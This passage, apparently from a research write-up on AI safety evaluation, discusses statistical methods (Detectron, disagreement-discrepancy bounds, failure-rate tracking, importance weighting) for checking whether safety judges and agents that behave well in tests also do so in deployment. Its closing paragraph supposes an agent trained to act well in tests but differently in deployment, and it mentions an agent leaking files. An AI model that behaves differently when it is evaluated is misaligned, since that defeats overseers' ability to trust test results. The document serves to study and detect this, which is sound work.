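where n and m are the numbers of original and new items. Suppose a safety judge is wrong on 5 percent of generated transcripts, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 percent of those and 18 percent of real ones. With 2,000 transcripts of each kind and δ = 0.05, the judge's error rate on real transcripts is at most 5 + 15 + 6.1 = 26.1 percent.

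Rosenfeld and Garg's limit can be much lower than the Ben-David bound because it considers only disagreements with the classifier in use, rather than disagreements between any two classifiers in a class. In their experiments on images, the limit held in almost every case, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 percent. But a poorly trained critic makes the limit too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the limit's accuracy depends on how well the critic's training objective represents the actual discrepancy.

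Both methods can go wrong in cases like the two that opened this section. If the generated transcripts all contain a "Task:" mark, a new classifier might learn to agree with the judge when the mark is present and disagree when it is absent. Detectron could then raise an alarm, and the limit from Rosenfeld and Garg could be too high to be useful, even if the judge ignores the mark. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that Detectron is highly sensitive to features that distinguish populations. If the text is the same in both pools and only a hidden setting differs, neither method can detect the difference. Tracking the failure rate would give the right result in both cases, given enough labels.

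### Use with multi-step agents

Tracking the failure rate applies most directly to agents, because a tester can score a whole run as 0 for success or 1 for failure, however many steps it took. But the guarantee assumes that runs are independent, and runs by the same user or on the same project are not. Detecting a change in rare failures also requires many labels. Suppose a developer knows that an agent leaks a file in 0.1 percent of test runs. Even an ordinary test that checks the data once would need about 8,000 labelled deployment runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the rate had doubled. Labels from another model could reduce human reading, but Zhang and colleagues tested this on single answers, and judging a long run is harder.

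Cai and colleagues' method also works with any measure of failure, as long as the tester has labelled runs from deployment. The inputs could be the instruction and the list of tools, which exist before the agent acts. Differences in how the tools behave would then show up as changes in outcomes. Williams and colleagues made a similar split experimentally by rerunning a model on its own conversations.

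Importance weighting is practical for a run's starting conditions but quickly becomes unreliable for whole transcripts as they get longer. Suppose a real tool returns a warning at 60 percent of steps and its simulated version at 50 percent. Each simulated step with a warning has a weight of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and each step without one has a weight of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A transcript's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If the steps are independent, the effective sample size is 96 percent of the number of transcripts after one step but only 2 percent after 100 steps. A thousand 100-step transcripts would then have an effective sample size of about 20, so making the simulated tool more accurate would probably help more than weighting.

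Researchers could apply Detectron and the disagreement limit to safety judges with few changes. But Ginsberg and colleagues used images and medical records, and Rosenfeld and Garg used images, so their results don't show how well the methods would work on long transcripts.

Applying either method to an agent would be much harder. The developer would have to train a second agent that acts like the first in tests but differently in deployment, and decide which differences in a long run count as disagreement. If such an agent were easy to train, good test behaviour would be weak evidence of good behaviour in deployment, but this wouldn't show that the original agent behaves differently there.
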